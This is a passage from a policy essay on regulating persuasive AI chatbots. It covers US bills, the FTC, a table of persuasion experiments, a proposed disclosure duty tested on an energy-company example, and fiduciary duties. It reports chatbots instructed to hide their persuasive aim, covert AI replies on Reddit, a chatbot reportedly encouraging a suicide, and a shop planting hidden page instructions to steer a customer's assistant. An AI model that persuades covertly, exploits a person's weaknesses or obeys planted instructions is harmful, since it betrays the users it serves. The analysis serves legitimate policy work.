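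This was a sensible compromise, but the focus on deceptive intent also makes the law harder to enforce. New York's pricing act avoided this problem by basing the notice requirement on a company's use of data, regardless of intent.

Another objection is that people should answer bad speech with more speech. Kohls's critics could point out that his video was fake, and voters could compare their criticism with the original. California's lawmakers replied that voters would no longer know which images and recordings to trust. Mendez did not think this concern justified such a broad law.

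The argument for answering speech with more speech is weaker when the conversation is private. If a chatbot tells a voter that a candidate will cut her pension, the candidate's supporters can't respond because they never see the claim. A state could use this to justify requiring a notice or a record of the chatbot's instructions, but it would still have to explain why private canvassing by humans doesn't need the same requirement. Courts have not yet had to decide this question for a persuasive chatbot.

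### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Congress does not appear to have passed a general law on persuasive chatbots or adverts in AI assistants by early December 2026. Several bills from 2025 would cover parts of the problem:

- The GUARD Act would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes, and would ban AI companions for children.
- The Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would restrict the use of surveillance data to set individual prices and wages.
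- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would ban certain deceptive AI-made images and recordings of federal candidates.

None of the three would require a company to disclose the purpose of a persuasive chatbot or the profile it used. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their supporters would have to introduce them again.

President Trump tried to limit state regulation of AI with an executive order in December 2025. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful output. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a company that ignored a state AI law would be relying on a court or Congress to agree with the president.

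The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including adverts disguised as something else. In 2023 Michael Atleson, then an FTC lawyer, wrote in staff guidance that people should know if an AI system is steering them toward a product because of a commercial relationship. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from users' engagement and what they do with personal information from conversations. The orders were part of a study and did not create new disclosure duties.

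The FTC can already act against companies that make false promises to users. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after assuring users that they couldn't, the agency could treat the assurance as deceptive, as it did with the false privacy promise in Kogan's app. Acting against a company that made no promise about how its chatbot used people's weaknesses would be harder, because the FTC would have to show that the omission was misleading or that the practice was unfair.

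## A definition and a disclosure duty tested against the cases

A regulator that wants companies to disclose AI persuasion needs a definition that covers the troubling cases and leaves out ordinary adverts and tutors. It could test a definition against past campaigns and experiments. Most of these tried to change opinions, but companies may use persuasive chatbots mainly to sell things.

### A chatbot that recommended books

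In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each person chose a book from a real catalogue to receive, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, not significantly more. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did.

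The table compares this experiment with eight earlier cases. The effects use different measures, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Case | Personal profile used | Live adaptation | Purpose concealed | Sponsor concealed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | Predicted personality scores | No | The use of personality scores | Unknown | None measured |
| Beauty adverts matched to personality | One like, as a sign of personality | No | Only the matching | No | About 5 extra purchases per 100,000 women |
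| Facebook's emotion experiment | No | No | Yes | No, but the experiment was secret | About 1 fewer positive word per 1,000 |
| Personalized replies on Reddit | Five inferred attributes | Not part of the published method | Yes | Yes | 18.0% won a delta, against 16.8% for generic replies |
| AI against elite debaters | No | Yes | People didn't know whether they faced an AI | No outside sponsor | 4.6 points more than the debaters |
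| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | The person's view of basic income | Yes | Yes | No outside sponsor | 0.034 standard deviations |
| British campaign chatbot | No | Yes | Yes, except in one group | Described only as "a campaign" | 12.6 points with no notice, 6.3 with its purpose disclosed |
| Headset chatbot | Heart rate and pupil size | Yes | The sensing, at first | No outside sponsor | 1.42 points on a 7-point rating |
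| Chatbot selling books | What the shopper typed | Yes | Yes | Yes, though the sponsorship was simulated | 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 22.4% with search |

In all of these cases except Facebook's, someone had decided in advance what the other person should think, buy or do. People also lacked at least one important fact about the attempt, except in the British group that read the chatbot's instructions.

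The cases differ most in their use of profiles, but whether a system had a profile is a poor predictor of the size of its effect. The AI systems that beat the debaters had no profiles, and the profiles used on Reddit made no clear difference. Most of the large effects came from conversations.

Hiding the purpose can also make a chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their bookselling chatbot to conceal its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot that slipped in arguments about basic income had very little effect. A deployer may therefore do best with a chatbot that argues strongly for something without revealing that it was told to.

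### Four ways to define it

A definition based on data would cover any AI system that uses personal data or inferences to shape what it tells someone. An inspector could usually apply it using a company's records. But the definition would cover the Google DeepMind assistant that remembered people's earlier conversations about relationships, even though that assistant had no particular conclusion to promote, and it would miss the AI systems that beat the debaters.

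The European ban on manipulation depends partly on the technique used. El-Sayed and colleagues, who distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both. A definition based on technique could cover a chatbot that uses peer pressure to help someone stop smoking but miss the British campaign chatbot, which hid its goal while arguing with facts and evidence.

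A regulator could instead define AI persuasion by measured capability. A rule based on that definition would cover a model that beats champion debaters, even when an accountant uses it to check a spreadsheet. It would not cover the chatbot with hidden arguments about basic income if the regulator judged that chatbot by its tiny effect in use.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI systems persuade better than experts in studies but finds no evidence of similar persuasion outside them. That absence proves little on its own, but it is another good reason not to treat a capability test score as a measure of a model's effect on the public.

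The deployer's purpose is closer to what people object to, and companies often write it down. But a definition based on purpose alone would cover every advert, including the puzzle game's ordinary promise of "intense action". It would also miss harm that nobody planned. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him.

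### Combining purpose with method

A combined definition does better. A disclosure duty could apply when an AI system meets both of these conditions:

1. The deployer has set it the aim of changing what people believe or choose, whether through instructions, training or payment for results.
2. The system writes or rewrites messages for an individual in pursuit of that aim, and either uses inferences about that person or adapts to their replies.

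The duty would cover the personalized Reddit replies and all five conversational cases in the table. It would leave out the beauty adverts, because people wrote them for a whole group, and Facebook's experiment, because the software only selected posts. Existing rules on adverts and feeds fit those two cases better. The duty would cover OpenAI's automatic changes to adverts if its software rewrote a headline based on an inference about the reader.

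The definition would not cover the generic Reddit replies if each account posted only once, because the system had no profile of the person it was replying to and no chance to adapt. Requiring accounts to identify themselves as AI would address that case better than broadening the definition.

The definition would also cover helpful systems, such as an app that someone downloads to stop smoking, because the app has an aim and adapts to the user. Since the user chose that aim, a short confirmation during setup would be enough notice. A full exemption would tempt companies to label their sales assistants as coaches to avoid disclosure.

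### A notice, a record and a report

With a notice alone, the public would have to rely on the deployer's honesty, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be open to audit. The duty could therefore have three layers.

| Layer | Who provides it | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person | The deployer | Before the first attempt to persuade, and again when the system starts using a new inference | That it is an AI system, who is behind it, its aim, the inferences it uses and how to switch them off |
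| Record for auditors and approved researchers | The deployer, using logs from the company that supplies the model | Throughout the system's use | Instructions, training goals, model versions, types of inference, notices shown and results of tests |
| Report to a regulator | Deployers above a certain size | Before launch, once a year and after a serious incident | Aims, number of people reached, measured effects, complaints and incidents |

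The deployer sets the aim, so it should be responsible for the notice. If another company is paying, that sponsor should have to declare its interest truthfully to the deployer, as sponsors of political adverts in the EU already must.

Auditors could catch false statements by comparing the notice with the system's instructions and the company's contracts. They could also pose as customers with different histories and check whether the system treats them as the company claims. Salvi and colleagues point out that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. Refusing access should therefore carry a penalty at least as large as the one for a false notice, because otherwise a dishonest company would do better to hide its records.

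The evidence on whether notices protect people is mixed. In the British trial, revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions roughly halved its effect. In the book experiment, one group was warned that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In that group, 55.5% still chose a promoted product, compared with 61.2% without the warning and label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

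People may care less about being steered when they are choosing a free book than when they are forming a political opinion. The British notice was also more specific, since it quoted an order to hide the chatbot's goal. Either could explain the difference, and neither trial provides enough evidence to choose between them. For now, a regulator shouldn't expect a sales notice to halve a chatbot's influence. The stronger reason to require one is that customers are entitled to know whose interests the chatbot serves.

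### Rosenberg's rules

Rosenberg, who described persuasion as a feedback loop, would go further than disclosure. In an essay on human resilience, Rosenberg (2026) proposed these rules for conversational AI:

- An AI agent may not use a feedback loop to talk people into anything they did not explicitly ask it to help with.
- Even when people do ask, such loops should be limited to medical, health and educational uses, with consent in each case.
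- An agent must tell people whenever it speaks on behalf of a third party, such as a sponsor. Rosenberg would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising entirely.

In an article for the policy institute CEPA, Rosenberg called records of what persuades each user "persuasion profiles". Rosenberg's paper *Conversational Agents And the Ethical Risks of Human Manipulation* suggested banning the storage of such data. This is one of the more practical proposals, because an inspector can search a database for such a profile. The ban would be harder to apply to an assistant that keeps whole conversations, because a model could later work out from them what persuades the user.

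The list of permitted uses is too short. It would forbid a budgeting coach even when the user had asked for help with saving, since budgeting is not medical, health or educational in the usual sense. The rule on third parties is too narrow. A company that uses a chatbot to sell its own products isn't speaking for a third party, so its customers would get no notice. The combined definition covers both cases but requires disclosure instead of a ban.

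### Notices that software can read

An on-screen notice does not help a customer who never sees it. *Adapting UK consumer protection for AI* (Dzhingarov, 2026) describes this problem with paid-for articles. British law requires a publisher to make the payment clear, but the label usually sits above the headline or at the bottom of the page, outside the main text. When an AI assistant uses the article to answer a question about care homes or energy tariffs, it may omit the label, even if the publisher and the advertiser have both obeyed the law.

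Dzhingarov wants Britain's competition regulator to consider requiring a standard mark in the page's code as well as the visible label. The same approach could work for persuasive chatbots. If a customer's AI assistant negotiated with a shop's sales agent, the shop could send its notice in a standard format with separate fields for the sponsor, the aim and the inferences used. The rules would also need to require the customer's assistant to pass the notice on to the customer, who otherwise wouldn't see it.

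A mark in the code wouldn't stop a seller from tricking the assistant. Legal Theory Blog's *Cohen-Sasson on Machine Manipulation* (2026) introduces the legal scholar Or Cohen-Sasson's theory of "machine manipulation", in which someone covertly shapes the information an AI assistant receives to divert it from its task. A shop could do this by hiding an instruction in its web page to choose its product. Its notice about payment could be accurate even if the hidden text influenced the assistant's choice. Auditors would therefore have to examine everything the shop sends to assistants, including text that human visitors can't see.

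### An energy company's assistant

Suppose an energy company runs an AI assistant in its app. A customer has paid late twice and asks whether she can spread a large bill over several months. The system infers that she is worried about money. The company has told it to present a two-year fixed tariff to such customers as protection against sudden bills.

She pays £140 a month on a variable tariff. The fixed tariff costs £148 a month, with a £150 fee for leaving early. If prices stay the same, switching will cost her an extra £192 over two years. She will save money only if the variable tariff averages more than about 6% above its current price over that time.

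The company's instruction gives the assistant a set aim, and the assistant uses an inference to pursue it, so the duty applies. Before it mentions the tariff, the customer sees this notice:

> This is an AI assistant run by your energy company. We have instructed it to persuade you to switch to our two-year fixed tariff. It is using our guess that you are worried about money. We based this on two late payments and your question about spreading a bill. At today's prices, the fixed tariff would cost you £8 a month more, and leaving early would cost £150. You can correct the guess, stop us from using it, or compare all our tariffs without a recommendation.

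An AI label would have given her only part of the information in the first sentence. New York's pricing notice would not have appeared, because everyone pays the same price for the fixed tariff.

She reads the notice and continues. When she objects to paying £8 more, the assistant stops mentioning the price and talks about certainty. She then stops the company from using its guess and keeps her old tariff. The company's record follows.

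| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Aim | Move customers from the variable tariff to the two-year fixed tariff |
| Instruction | If a customer seems worried about money, present the fixed tariff as protection against sudden bills |
| Inference | Worried about money, with a confidence of 4 out of 5 |
| Basis | Two late payments and a question about spreading a bill |
| Adaptation | After an objection to the price, changed the argument from cost to certainty |
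| Notice | Displayed before the first mention of the tariff |
| Outcome | Customer turned off the inference and did not switch |
| Company's test on similar customers | 18% switched when the assistant used the inference, and 11% when it did not |

In its annual report, the company states that the assistant used this inference with 60,000 customers. The regulator can multiply that by the 7-point difference in the company's test and estimate that the inference caused about 4,200 extra switches. If prices stayed the same, those customers would together pay about £800,000 more over two years. None of them could have discovered this from their own conversation.

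An auditor then opens two test accounts that differ only in their payment history, and asks through each to pay a bill in instalments. The assistant offers a payment plan to the account that has always been paid on time, but only the fixed tariff to the one that has been paid late. The notice was accurate, so the company has met its duty to disclose. But the regulator now has evidence to help it decide whether the practice is unfair under consumer law, and whether to require the company to offer everyone the payment plan.

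### Objections

People might soon ignore such notices. A person quoted by The State News (2026), a student newspaper, also expected repeated reminders that a companion chatbot isn't human to make them feel lonelier. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) opposes relying on warning labels but supports disclosing paid content. This distinction is useful because people can act on a specific fact they didn't already know. Notices should therefore appear when a system begins to persuade someone or uses a new inference, rather than every half hour. The record and the report don't depend on anyone reading the notice.

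The record itself creates a privacy risk, because a file of customers' money worries would be valuable to thieves and embarrassing if leaked. The company could reduce this risk by storing the inference and its basis without the full conversation, deleting entries after a fixed period, and giving researchers only the instructions and overall results. Auditors could also use test accounts to examine the system's behaviour without reading real customers' messages. Some risk would remain, and for a mental health chatbot, banning persuasive uses of the data might be better than keeping a detailed record of them.

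Dishonest persuaders will ignore the duty, as the Zurich researchers ignored the forum's rule on AI content. *Regulating AI Persuasion*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, notes that anyone in the world can run a persuasive campaign cheaply with open-source models. A disclosure duty would do little against a foreign group that hides its identity. It would still cover companies with customers, bank accounts and reputations to lose, and those companies may reach far more people. Once authorities had found a hidden campaign, the duty would also give them a simpler violation to prove, because they wouldn't need to show that the campaign impaired anyone's decision.

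Health advice is a harder case because a notice can also weaken accurate advice. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly use persuasive services for education and weight loss. Those users have chosen the aim, so a one-line confirmation shouldn't put them off. Someone who asks a health service a neutral question hasn't agreed to persuasion, so the service should disclose it, even if that weakens accurate advice. The service can reduce this effect by including its reasons and sources in the notice.

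The duty would not apply to persuasion that nobody intended, such as the chatbot's reported encouragement in the Belgian case. A regulator could narrow this gap by treating an effect as a set aim once the company has learned of it and chosen to keep it for its own benefit. This would cover a company that finds in tests that its chatbot discourages people from cancelling subscriptions, and leaves it unchanged because profits have risen. A company that has not yet discovered a harm has no such aim to disclose, so safety testing would still be needed for those harms.

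### Bans and limits on data

For some uses, disclosure is too weak, because people can know that a company is exploiting their loneliness and still be persuaded. A narrow ban on using inferred loneliness, illness or financial distress to make a sale would be reasonable, and an inspector could enforce it from the same record. It should cover the energy company's instruction but let the assistant offer a payment plan to someone in difficulty. A ban on all adaptive persuasion would also stop a sales chatbot from answering a customer's honest objection.

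Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes "datarails", which would keep research on behavioural economics and neuroscience out of models' training data. The excluded research would include work on loss aversion (the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains), anchoring (the influence of the first number someone sees) and how rewards and time pressure affect decisions. Skladany argues that developers can't rely only on blocking dangerous output, because it is nearly impossible to block all of it.

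Skladany's proposal is unlikely to achieve much. A model trained without psychology journals could still learn the same tactics from novels, adverts and sales scripts. Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's lead over debaters to the amount of information it supplied, which the proposed limits would barely affect. Removing the research could also make models worse at recognizing manipulation or helping people avoid it.

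Limits on the use of customers' data, such as Utah's restriction on using messages to therapy chatbots for advertising, are more promising because they address what a particular deployer does. Such a limit would have prevented the energy company from using the question about spreading a bill in its sales pitch, but not from pitching the same tariff to everyone.

### Duties of loyalty

Another alternative is to require some AI systems to serve their users' interests. Lawyers already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which is the central obligation of a fiduciary, someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, would impose this duty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents, starting in areas such as health care and finance. They set out four obligations:

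- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
- Use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure alone can't resolve a conflict of interest because users may never see the options an agent rejected. An AI travel agent could book an expensive partner hotel without mentioning a cheaper one with better reviews. Private lawsuits wouldn't solve this either, since users rarely notice such steering and each loses little. Their paper therefore also proposes that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorized actions and financial damage.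 But an agent that steered customers as its deployer wished might never produce an obvious incident, so a report on the system's aims would still be necessary.

Legal scholars disagree about whether this needs a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it does, because the traditional law of agency requires users to directly control whoever acts for them. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that American courts can already impose fiduciary duties on deployers, based on how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. Marks would not let a company escape these duties through its terms of service. Marks argues that an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries failed because people don't entrust a platform with a defined task, whereas companies now sell AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions.

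Where it applies, a duty of loyalty protects people better than disclosure does, but it doesn't suit every persuader. Owens, in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, calls fiduciary standards for AI agents a necessary starting point that is probably not enough on its own. A political party's chatbot can't owe loyalty to every voter it argues with, and most customers don't expect a shop's sales assistant to put their interests before the shop's. Voters and customers still need to know whose interests the system serves.

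If the energy company marketed its assistant as "your personal energy adviser", Marks's test could require the company to act like one. It would then have to tell the customer about the payment plan and could not push a tariff that was bad for her, even if it clearly disclosed its aim. If the company openly presented the assistant as a sales agent, the disclosure duty and the narrow ban would provide most of her protection.
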